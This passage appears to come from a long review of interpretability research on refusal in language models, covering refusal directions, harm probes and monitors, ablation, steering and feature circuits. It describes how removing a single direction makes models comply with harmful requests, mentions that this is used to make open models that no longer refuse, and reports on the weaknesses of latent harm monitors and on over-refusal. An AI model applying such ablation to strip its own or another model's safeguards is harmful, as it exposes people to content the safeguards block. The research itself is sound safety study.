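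Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect otherwise. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of each direction from the effect of where it was added. Still, the fact that the refusal direction did so little on the instruction tokens fits the idea that refusal takes shape later.

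Whatever different topics share at the template tokens may be only the commitment to refuse, rather than what triggers the refusal. A harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction is a better candidate for a general trigger because it comes earlier, changes the model's answers about the request and can cause a refusal.

If these models refuse many XSTest questions while representing them as harmless, something other than a harm trigger must cause those refusals. Zhao and colleagues think that shallow features of the wording may be responsible. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues added harm words to prompts, nearly every refusal treated the added word as part of the request. Both accounts could be right, because a word such as "strangle" in a question about trading doesn't change what the user wants, while an extra word for a serious harm may.

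### One harmfulness direction or several

Zhao and colleagues also computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of several categories of harm, and found that these varied more than the refusal directions for the same categories. They then used the reply-inversion test to see how well each direction generalized in Qwen2. All the test requests concerned hate, harassment or violence, and they measured how often subtracting a direction made the model answer "No", using the best layer in each case.

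The direction from the same category and the one for adult content both worked 100% of the time. The one for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and an average over all the categories worked 52% of the time. Some categories seem to share a representation that others use only in part. On these numbers, Qwen2 has neither a single harmfulness direction that serves every topic equally nor a separate one for each topic.

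The researchers also built a harm detector from the same activations, and it had a related problem. It computes the score s at the last instruction token, averages it over the layers and labels the request harmful if the result is positive. With a reference set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, the Qwen2 version correctly classed 92% of wrongly refused harmless prompts as harmless. But it detected only 21.5% of the sexual material in a set of texts that OpenAI had collected for content moderation. Adding a small number of sexual examples to the reference set raised this to 94.1%.

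As in the toy example, a detector in a real model can do well on familiar topics and miss a new one almost entirely. The Llama 2 detector caught 82.3% of the sexual material without any extra examples, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is because Llama 2's harmfulness directions are more similar across categories. If so, some models may have a more general representation of harmfulness than others. However, many of the moderation texts are not requests, so the extra examples may have trained the detector on a new kind of text as well as a new topic.

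*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) retested this detector and got a pooled AUROC of only 0.65. Part of the shortfall came from the method. Reading one layer instead of averaging over all of them raised the figure to 0.741, and learning the direction instead of subtracting averages raised it to 0.806. But according to the title, such monitors do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same rate of false alarms. If models often represented harm correctly but then refused or answered wrongly, a monitor that reads the representation should do better than the behaviour. The separation that Zhao and colleagues found may be real but matter for a fairly small share of prompts.

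Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed. Fine-tuning can evidently change what a model does about harm without much changing how it represents harm. This experiment doesn't show whether training a model to refuse more also leaves that representation largely unchanged.

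### Refusals from ignorance

Models also decline questions they can't answer, such as questions about people who don't exist. These refusals don't involve harm, so comparing them with safety refusals helps indicate how much of the signal near the reply is about harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with matched sets of four questions on the same topic and in the same format.

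In their example, all four questions ask for a phone number. The model should decline to give the number of a character in a novel, because no such number exists, and the number of a named person who lives in the user's building, to protect that person's privacy. It should answer the two controls, which ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. Each control had to start the same way as the original question and share at least half of the words with it.

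The researchers started with 600 candidate pairs over 20 topics and ended with 213 complete sets. They kept a set only if all six models refused the two questions meant for refusal and answered the two controls. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that the researchers had trained further, first to decline questions it didn't know the answer to and then to decline unsafe requests.

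They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted each control's activation from its partner's, and averaged the differences. This gave one average shift for ignorance and one for safety. The cosine similarity between the two shifts peaked at 0.699 to 0.794, a quarter to halfway through the layers.

| Model | Peak cosine of the two shifts | Safety probe, tested on safety | Safety probe, tested on ignorance | Ignorance probe, tested on ignorance | Ignorance probe, tested on safety |
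|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.794 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.947 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3-8B, further trained | 0.745 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.960 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.962 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained | 0.750 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.962 | 0.597 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.711 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.962 | 0.586 |
| Gemma-2-9B, further trained | 0.699 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.956 | 0.595 |

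A cosine of 0.7 is weaker evidence of similarity at this token than it would be elsewhere. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimates that activations near the end of the template vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can have a high cosine by chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile of chance cosines is 0.42. Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.789 in that model, which is still well above this level, although the two studies may not have measured activations at the same layer.

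Some of their supporting evidence adds no information beyond c, the cosine between the two shifts. They scale each shift to length 1 and split it into a part along the direction halfway between the two and a remainder. The part along this common direction has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, but that length always equals √((1 + c)/2). Even two shifts at right angles would give 0.71.

They also argue that shared templates can't explain why the raw activations on the two kinds of refusal are so similar (0.898 in Llama-3-8B), because the value for the controls is different. But the controls are more similar (0.938), as one would expect if the templates produced the similarity. The shifts are better evidence because subtracting a matched control removes most of the template's effect.

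The last four columns of the table give probe accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained to separate unsafe questions from their controls did about as well on ignorance as on safety, at 0.80 to 0.86. A probe trained on ignorance did very well on its own task but scored only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and in 125 matched examples derived from XSTest.

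Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on a shared component, while refusals from ignorance depend more on a later step that checks whether the model can answer. A simpler possible explanation is that a probe trained on the ignorance questions learns to spot unfamiliar names, because most of those questions contain an invented name or thing. Such a probe would do very well on them and fail on safety questions, which contain none. The safety questions may offer no such easy cue, so a probe trained on them would have to rely on whatever the two kinds of refusal have in common. A threshold that suits one set of questions can also be wrong for the other, which would lower the accuracy even if the direction itself worked for both.

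The two kinds of refusal diverge later in the network. The part of the shift specific to ignorance stays near zero until the last few layers. When the researchers translated the final-layer directions into words, the direction shared by both kinds favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two kinds separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction made models refuse control questions more often, strongly in the further-trained Llama but only weakly in the Gemma version. The researchers describe the process as committing to a refusal first and specifying its grounds afterwards.

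These results suggest that much of what a probe finds at the last token isn't about danger. A representation of sensitive content should not be active when someone asks for a fictional character's phone number, whereas a shared commitment to decline would be active for both that request and a sensitive one. The results therefore favour a shared step close to the output, though they don't exclude a harm trigger that feeds into it from earlier tokens, which Son and colleagues didn't examine.

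Their probes aren't tested on new topics, either. Each set of four covers a single topic, so a probe trained on safety and tested on ignorance sees the same 20 topics both times. Training on some of the topics and testing on the rest would test generality better, and the data would allow it.

### Whether the direction tracks the form of a request

A critic on an online forum has argued that refusal directions have little to do with danger. Standard collections of harmful prompts consist mostly of commands, such as requests to write a tutorial, so a direction could be measuring how much a text looks like a typical instruction. The critic tested this with commands and plain descriptions about both bombs and candles. A text's position along the direction depended far more on whether it was a command than on whether it was about bombs. The direction also ranked harmful prompts in nearly the same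 order in base models, which have had no training as assistants and hardly refuse.

This critique is based on an unusual direction, derived from stock phrases of refusing and agreeing, with activations averaged over the whole text instead of read at a template token. More importantly, matched pairs hold form constant. In Son and colleagues' data, the question about the neighbour and the question about the management office have the same grammar and nearly the same words, so a direction that tracked only form would show no consistent difference between them. Zhang and colleagues controlled form more tightly by comparing a harm word with a neutral word at the end of the same prompt.

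The point about base models is partly correct, but it supports the critique less than it seems to. Across 18 pairs of base models and their assistant versions, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models' activations. The assistant versions differed in that their layers wrote refusal into the residual stream more strongly and more specifically. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning connects refusal to representations of harm learned in pretraining.

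A signal in the base model needn't be the refusal direction of the finished assistant. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction the same way in the base and assistant versions of the open model OLMo-3, and the cosine between the two directions was only 0.155. That is about twice what chance would produce, so the base model contains only a weak forerunner of the assistant's direction. Noise can't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The comparison comes from one model, but it shows how base models could rank prompts in a similar order without having the direction that later causes refusal.

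The critique is still partly right, because directions derived from unmatched prompts probably do reflect some of the prompts' form. This includes the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, whose harmful and harmless prompts came largely from different collections. However, that direction's effect on the model's answer about harm is hard to explain by form alone.

Matching also doesn't stop a direction from responding to form in other texts. The critic built a second direction from pairs of commands that differed only in content, and it too responded mostly to form when applied to a mix of commands and descriptions. Descriptions and commands differ in many of the activation's numbers, so almost any direction can capture some of that difference. Scores are therefore comparable only between prompts of the same form, which may partly explain why the harm detector did so badly on moderation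 texts.

The prompts in a matched pair still differ in the words that make one of them harmful. If "bomb" replaces "candle", a probe can succeed by detecting "bomb", just as the ten-category readout could succeed by detecting the names of drugs. Matching rules out the form of the request as an explanation for a probe's success, but vocabulary remains a possible explanation unless the test prompts come from topics whose words were not in the probe's training data.

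## What happens when a refusal direction is removed or added

Researchers use ablation and steering to test whether refusals depend on what probes find in the activations. Some people also use ablation to make versions of open models that no longer refuse, but this section covers it only as a way to measure what refusal depends on.

### One direction in 13 models

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from experiments on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted each model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and template token, then chose one direction per model based on its effects on a separate set of prompts.

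Removing the chosen direction from each model sharply reduced refusals of 100 new harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to physical harm. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests. In Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction increased refusals of 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

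Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so they also had a classifier judge whether each reply was safe. Removing the direction cut Llama-3-8B's share of safe replies from 97% to 15%, which means some replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Llama-3-70B, for example, agreed to prove that the Earth is flat but then explained that it is round.

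The evidence that the direction is necessary is weaker for Llama 2. Its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 63% with no system prompt, but to only 4% with the default one. This model can evidently withhold harmful content without the direction when instructed to.

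### What the controls rule out

A fall in refusals means little if removing the direction also damages the model's other behavior, so Arditi and colleagues rejected candidate directions whose removal changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. They also rejected directions from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output may represent little more than the words "I cannot", in which case removing it would only stop the model from writing them.

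Removing the refusal direction changed scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3-8B normally rejected the premise, but without the direction it suggested reasons for a cover-up. The normal answer contained no apology, so the direction seems to affect more than whether a reply starts with one.

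Random directions are a common control, but they are more useful for steering than for ablation. In steering, a researcher can add a random direction with the same length as the refusal direction, so both changes are the same size. In ablation, the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction, which is usually very little for a random one. With activations of 2,560 numbers, as in the small model Qwen3-4B, that part is typically 1/√2560, or about 2%, of the activation's length, so removing it would rarely change anything. A fairer control would subtract as much along a random direction as ablation removes along the refusal direction.

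Two interventions can also reduce refusals equally but change the model's other behavior by different amounts. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the refusal direction and subtracting the whole direction from every activation at one layer both lowered refusals to 1%. But the model's average error in predicting its own normal replies to harmless prompts rose from 0.195 to 0.441 under subtraction, and only to 0.213 under ablation. Ablation removes only what is present along the direction, whereas subtraction also pushes the activations for harmless prompts into a region where they don't normally lie.

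### Several directions with similar effects

Subtracting averages gives one direction for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) used optimisation to search for directions that reduced refusal when removed and caused it when added, while otherwise changing replies to harmless prompts as little as possible. The paper tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

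The optimised directions had fewer side effects than those found by subtraction. Removing the direction found by subtraction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it only to 56.7. Subtraction therefore captures some information that isn't needed to control refusal.

They then looked for whole families of directions. A cone contains every direction that one can make by mixing a few basic directions with weights that are never negative:

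r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

In all the models they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal. The basis directions b of each cone are at right angles to one another. As the researchers added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from a cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

A cone can exist even if the model has only one rule for refusing. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (0.8, 0.8, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first two numbers add up to more than 1. Removing either of the first two axes lowers the sum to 0.8 and stops the refusal, and so does removing any combination of the two with non-negative weights. An experimenter would therefore find a two-dimensional cone.

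Directions at right angles can also influence each other, because later layers compute new activations from earlier ones. Removing one direction early on may change how strongly a later layer writes the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with pairs of perpendicular refusal directions, so they proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer,

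cos(x, u) = cos(x₋ᵥ, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵤ, v)

Here x is the normal activation at a layer, and x₋ᵥ is the activation at that layer when the researchers remove v there and at all earlier layers. Removing either direction must not change how strongly the other is present.

Several directions came close to meeting this criterion at the last token and still affected refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction was weaker than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together led to fewer refusals, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the single direction found by subtraction.

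Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. The results suggest that several parts of the activation contribute independently to refusal, but a later step might still add those contributions and compare the total with one threshold, as in the example. They also optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

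### Eleven kinds of refusal

All these directions come from harmful requests, but models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues therefore derived directions from 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six sets involve safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Four contain requests that treat the model as a person, require an ability it lacks, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. The last set comes from XSTest.

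In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Repeated samples of the same kind of prompt gave directions with average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the others. These cosines may overstate how similar the directions are, because every set except XSTest used the same pool of harmless prompts for the subtraction, and any peculiarity of that pool would appear in ten of the 11 directions.

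Joad and colleagues compared the effects of steering on 200 prompts, half of which a model should refuse. Before steering, the model refused 50% of the prompts it should refuse and 50% of those it should answer. The table shows what happened when they steered Gemma strongly along each direction. For the last column, a judge model classified the main reason given in replies to 25 harmful prompts for each direction.

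| Source of the direction | Refused, of prompts it should refuse (%) | Refused, of harmless prompts (%) | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 100 | 97 | Lacks the ability (100%) |
| Incomplete request | 92 | 94 | Request unclear (76%) |
| No determinate answer | 96 | 93 | Lacks the ability (92%) |
| Unsupported ability | 98 | 97 | Lacks the ability (100%) |
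| Safety, CoCoNot prompts | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (56%) |
| Crime | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Unqualified advice | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Safety, WildGuardMix prompts | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| XSTest | 98 | 100 | Safety or ethics (60%) |

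Every direction made Gemma refuse harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, so none made it better at telling the two apart. The refusal rates were so close to 100% that the directions could differ only a little, which makes the results at lower strengths more informative. Both kinds of refusal also rose together at those strengths with every direction, though somewhat more gradually with the four non-safety directions. Qwen was an exception, since steering it along the direction for incomplete requests left its refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

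The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. A model steered along the direction for being treated as a person, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. Steering along the direction derived from requests for unqualified advice led it to add that it wasn't a lawyer. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where the direction for being treated as a person most often produced safety reasons. Still, these directions seem to contain some information about why the model should refuse, in addition to making it refuse.

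Ablation showed larger differences. Removing the safety direction stopped nearly all safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the four non-safety sets. Joad and colleagues infer that the non-safety refusals rely on additional components.

Some refusals could also remain if all refusals had the same cause. Suppose that safety requests shift the activation by (1, 1, 0) and incomplete requests shift it by (1, 0, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues found. Removing the safety direction changes the shift for incomplete requests to (0.5, −0.5, 1). This leaves half of the shared first number, which may be enough to cause some refusals.

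Joad and colleagues also derived one direction from a mixture of all 11 sets. Removing it stopped 70% of refusals in Llama, 81% in Gemma and 87% in Qwen. This is good evidence that the 11 kinds of refusal don't use entirely separate routes. If each kind had its own axis, the average direction would contain only a little of each, and removing it would leave 10/11 of every signal. A component shared by all the kinds would be much more prominent in the average.

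However, removing the general safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals on the same pool of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with its near-complete effect on safety refusals, or with Arditi and colleagues' result for Llama-3-8B, so it is uncertain how much of refusal is shared across kinds of refusal and how much is specific to each.

### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama to find what the directions share. For each kind of refusal, they kept the ten features most disproportionately active on prompts the model correctly refused, compared with prompts it correctly answered. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, but many others appeared for only one or a few, such as features linked to legal disclaimers or to terse "I don't understand" replies.

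Steering with the average of a kind's ten features reproduced the general rise in refusals. Random sets of ten had much weaker and less regular effects, so the result depends on which features the researchers chose.

The labels for some core features include harmful requests and prohibited content, but they are weak evidence that these features act as a general trigger. A language model helped to write the labels, and several features got different labels on different data. The same feature could seem to represent harm on safety prompts and a missing ability on others. Such a feature may only mark requests that the model is about to decline, especially since the researchers measured it immediately before the reply.

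The paper's appendix compares correct refusals of harmful prompts with over-refusals of harmless ones in Gemma. It measures the shift from answered harmless prompts to each group, and the cosine between the two shifts was only about 0.10. If an over-refusal were the usual reaction to harm triggered by mistake, the two shifts would probably be more alike.

The low cosine doesn't rule out a shared step, though. For example, if the first of two numbers represents harm and the second represents the decision to refuse, shifts of (10, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for wrongly refused ones also have a cosine of 0.10, even though both contain the same decision to refuse.

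### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm

The prompts in the 11 sets differ in topic and form as well as in the reason for declining. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by using matched pairs of prompts that share a template. In one pair, the first prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which is ambiguous because there is more than one, and the second specifies the 2006 film. Other pairs replace a real novel with an invented one, or replace picking a lock with drafting a meal plan. For each reason for declining, they derived a direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B, with a further check in Llama-3.2-3B.

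The directions in Qwen3-4B were nearly at right angles at the layers where steering worked best. The cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These comparisons involve slightly different layers, which may lower the values somewhat.

Son and colleagues also used matched prompts and found cosines of about 0.70 to 0.79 between the shifts for ignorance and safety. The difference may be partly because they kept only questions that their models actually refused, while Itai and colleagues chose pairs by what a model should do. Qwen3-4B also wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the researchers read its activations well before the final reply began. The directions may look less alike when the model hasn't yet committed to refusing. This is speculative because the two studies used different models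 and questions.

Steering along each direction changed the corresponding kind of abstention, mostly in the middle layers, while steering along random vectors had no effect. Steering early layers often made replies collapse into repetition or fail in similar ways, so the researchers left those layers out of the analysis.

Each direction also affected at least one other kind of abstention. When asked who played an invented character, the model normally abstained because it lacked the information, but it made up an actress after the researchers subtracted the harm direction. Overlap between the directions could cause part of this, even though their cosines are small. Moving an activation 16 units along the harm direction also moves it about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction, because the cosine between them is 0.19 (16 × 0.19 ≈ 3). Itai and colleagues found noticeable effects even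 at small steering strengths.

But the overlap between two directions is symmetric, so it can't explain the asymmetric effects of steering. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on unknown facts but not harm refusals, whereas steering along the harm direction changed both of the other kinds. The model refused every harmful test request before steering, so its harm refusals may have been too strong for a small push to change. Later layers may also respond differently to the same push. Either way, the cosine between two directions poorly predicts how much steering along one will affect the behaviour associated with the other.

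### Making a model refuse political questions

Steering can also make a model refuse more often on one subject, without any training. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero and colleagues steered Qwen3-Next-80B this way with a direction that separates politically sensitive prompts, largely about China, from general ones. They tested it on questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing, and on 100 general prompts.

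The model refused 25% of the political questions before steering. Weak steering raised this to nearly 50% with very little effect on general prompts, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest rise in general refusals. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model refused most general prompts too.

A single threshold for refusal would produce the same selectivity at low strengths, so the pattern doesn't show that the model has a separate detector for politics. Steering adds the same amount to every prompt, and enough of it pushes all of them past the threshold. If the model already refuses a quarter of political questions, many of the rest are probably close to the threshold and will cross it before a question about cooking does.

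A more useful comparison would include subjects that are sensitive but not political, such as harmless questions about drugs or sexual health. If the political direction acts on a general representation of sensitivity, refusals of those questions should rise before refusals of ordinary ones. The researchers would need to choose sensitive and ordinary questions that the model refuses about equally often before steering, because otherwise the sensitive questions might have started closer to the threshold for refusal.

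### Where in the model the direction acts

These experiments provide good evidence that many refusals share something that affects whether the model refuses. They provide much less evidence that this shared factor represents sensitive content upstream, rather than being a step in producing the output.

The method Arditi and colleagues used makes it particularly hard to tell why refusals fell. They found each direction at a template token but removed it at every layer and every token, including those of the user's request. The model may have lost information about harm while processing the request, lost the decision to refuse just before replying, or both. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, which makes it less likely that they removed only the words of an apology, but the decision to refuse could still form in earlier layers.

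Steering has a similar problem. When Gemma wrote about the dangers of yoga, the direction may have made it represent yoga as dangerous, or the model may have started to refuse and then written the kind of reason that usually follows. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test addresses this problem. In that test, the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment, but the refusal direction mostly didn't.

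Some evidence from base models suggests that the direction represents more than a decision to decline. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four chat models and measured activations along them in the corresponding base models, which don't refuse by default. The values were still high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Since this signal exists before refusal training, it presumably reflects something about the request, but the harmful and harmless prompts weren't matched, so it could partly reflect the request's form.

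For a more precise test, researchers could derive a refusal direction from one topic and remove it only at the tokens of the user's request, not at the template tokens. If the model also stopped refusing requests on other sensitive topics, they would still need to check whether it declined incomplete requests and questions about novels that don't exist. If it answered those too, the direction would probably affect declining in general rather than a reaction to sensitive content.

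## What feeds the decision to refuse

Intervening just before the model replies can't easily show whether each topic has its own path to refusal or different topics first activate a common representation of harm. Several groups have therefore worked backwards from the refusal to find which representations cause it and in what order.

### A refusal about bleach and ammonia

The most detailed account of a single refusal is Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It will advertise either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the two together because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Neither word alone justifies a refusal, so the model has to combine information from both before refusing.

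To trace the steps, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which interpretable features replace some of the original components. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the first word of the reply. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which others on one prompt. Anthropic trains Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers worked backwards from the word "I". They kept only the strongest links and grouped similar features by hand.

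In the simplified graph, the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the danger of mixing them. Those features activate features for harmful requests in general, which activate features for refusing. The refusal features then promote the word "I". The boundaries between the last few groups are fuzzy. The refusal features also suppress a separate group of features for warning the user, so that group stays mostly inactive.

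The graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by suppressing groups of features in the real model. When they suppressed the features for the danger of mixing the products, the model wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning because the intervention didn't cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply. When they suppressed the harmful-request features instead, the model didn't refuse immediately, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement.

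The second result is good evidence for a general trigger, at least on this prompt. The model still represented the specific danger, and that representation affected what it wrote, but didn't cause an immediate refusal without the general features. However, the researchers pushed those features well below zero rather than just removing them, so the effect may be larger than the features' normal contribution.

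### How specific harms connect to general ones

One prompt can't show whether other topics use the same path, so Lindsey and colleagues used the copy's weights to estimate how strongly pairs of features interact across prompts. By these estimates, features for assassination, criminals and blackmail feed into one general harmful-request feature, which feeds into refusal features. They also traced refusals of 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential.

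These connections led them to suggest that fine-tuning links specific harms, learned in pretraining, to general harmful-request features. They inferred this order from the kinds of text that activate the features and from finding few refusal features among those extracted using pretraining text alone. But a tool trained on text with few refusals may miss refusal features even if the model has them. Comparing the connections before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

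The backward search also started from a general feature, so it could only find topics that feed into that feature and would have missed any topic with its own path to refusal. The result suggests that a shared path exists, but doesn't show that every topic uses it.

The general features seem to depend on what the user is asking for as well as the topic. In another experiment, a prompt disguised the word "bomb", and the model pieced it together and began to answer before refusing. Features related to harmful requests or refusal were only weakly active when the model first wrote the word. Features for "making a bomb" became active later, once the model had written that phrase. When the researchers activated one of these features earlier, the harmful-request features became active too.

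### What the circuit leaves out

The copy takes the model's attention patterns as fixed, so the graphs don't show why information moves from one token to another. In the bomb example, the researchers suppressed features that mark the start of a new sentence. The model mostly refused directly when they kept attention fixed, but continued to answer when they let attention change in response. An important part of the refusal therefore depended on attention and was missing from the graph.

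The graphs also include only active features, which makes it hard to explain why a refusal doesn't happen. The tool may split one concept into several features, so the several dozen refusal features could be parts of fewer mechanisms, and the researchers treat the amount of sharing they find as a lower bound. They chose their examples from cases where the method worked, so we don't know how typical these circuits are.

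Claude also has a path to refusal for harmless questions it can't answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default in conversations, and recognising a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Strengthening the features for a known answer made the model name a sport for Batkin. But strengthening the features for an unfamiliar name didn't make it decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers think they have found only part of this circuit.

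Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the single refusal direction in earlier studies may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself. The main evidence is that suppressing general harm features stops refusals, much as removing that direction does. They allow that Claude may differ from the earlier models, because stronger safety training could make it necessary to intervene further upstream. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions mostly leave a model's judgment of harm unchanged, which also counts against reading the direction as harm, at least for the models they tested.

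### Features that could turn a harmless request into a refused one

Instead of tracing a refusal that has already happened, one can ask which early features would make a refusal more likely. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* did this in Gemma-2-2b-it, which has a refusal direction r at layer 15. The study measured how much the last token's projection onto r would change if the activation x at an earlier token t in layer 5 changed slightly:

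gₜ = ∂(x₁₅ · r) / ∂x₅,ₜ

It then scored each sparse-autoencoder feature by Σ gₜ · d, where d is the feature's direction and the sum is over the prompt's tokens. A high score means that slightly increasing the feature in layer 5 should strengthen the refusal signal in layer 15.

One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person, which Gemma normally provides. The highest-scoring feature was for sexual content, followed by features for sexual violence and domination. Adding the sexual-content feature to the prompt made Gemma refuse on the grounds that it couldn't generate sexually explicit material. The lowest-scoring features included those for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which fit a harmless reading of the request.

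A question about getting paid by a client gave similar results. Its high-scoring features included ones related to scams and hiding things, and adding the scam feature made Gemma refuse to explain how to scam people. On the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features changed the refusal signal less than the top-scoring ones did.

These scores predict what would happen if a sexual-content feature were more active. They don't show that a request for a hug normally activates it, and Gemma answered the request without steering. The scores are therefore better evidence about how an over-refusal could arise than about what caused any particular one.

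The researchers steered only the prompt tokens, and different features led Gemma to give different reasons for refusing the same request. This makes it more likely that the features changed how the model represented the request, and not only how it began its reply. Gemma may still have started refusing first and generated its reasons afterward.

The method selects features for their effect on one refusal direction, so the features it finds will always converge there. It doesn't show whether the features for sexual content and scams first combine into a general representation of harm between layers 5 and 15. The study also used only three prompts, which the researchers wrote to be borderline, and they chose layer 5 somewhat arbitrarily.

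*Refusal mechanisms*, an early study of Llama-2-7B-chat, found six attention heads (components of an attention layer) that contributed strongly to refusal. These heads carried a refusal signal for harmful instructions but not for harmless ones, and copying their outputs at a single token was enough to reproduce refusal, though imperfectly. If the model uses the same few heads for many topics, its processing of those topics probably converges by that point, but the heads could be carrying either a general representation of harm or a decision already made.

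### Common features and backup features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refuse. For each category, they searched among features similar to the refusal direction for those with the largest effect on the reply. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, which the researchers called common features. They called the rest specific.

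Suppressing the common features stopped many more refusals than suppressing the specific ones, even when the specific features came from the same category as the test prompts. In Llama, suppressing specific features alone had little effect. Labels for Llama's common features include compliance and approval, while the specific features seem to represent subjects such as violence and drugs. Yeo and colleagues therefore treat the common features as representing refusal and the specific ones as representing harm.

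They then suppressed the specific features to test whether these influence the common ones. This reduced the activation of the common features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. The probability that the reply began with "I" fell by 0.71 and 0.37, compared with 0.06 and 0.04. Separate kinds of harm therefore seem to activate a shared set of features.

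It is less clear whether this shared set is a general trigger. Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories used them, so they would have counted a feature that represented harm in general as common and labelled it "refusal". The search also favoured features close to the refusal direction, so it was probably more likely to find features tied to the reply. Joad and colleagues' shared core of features is similarly ambiguous.

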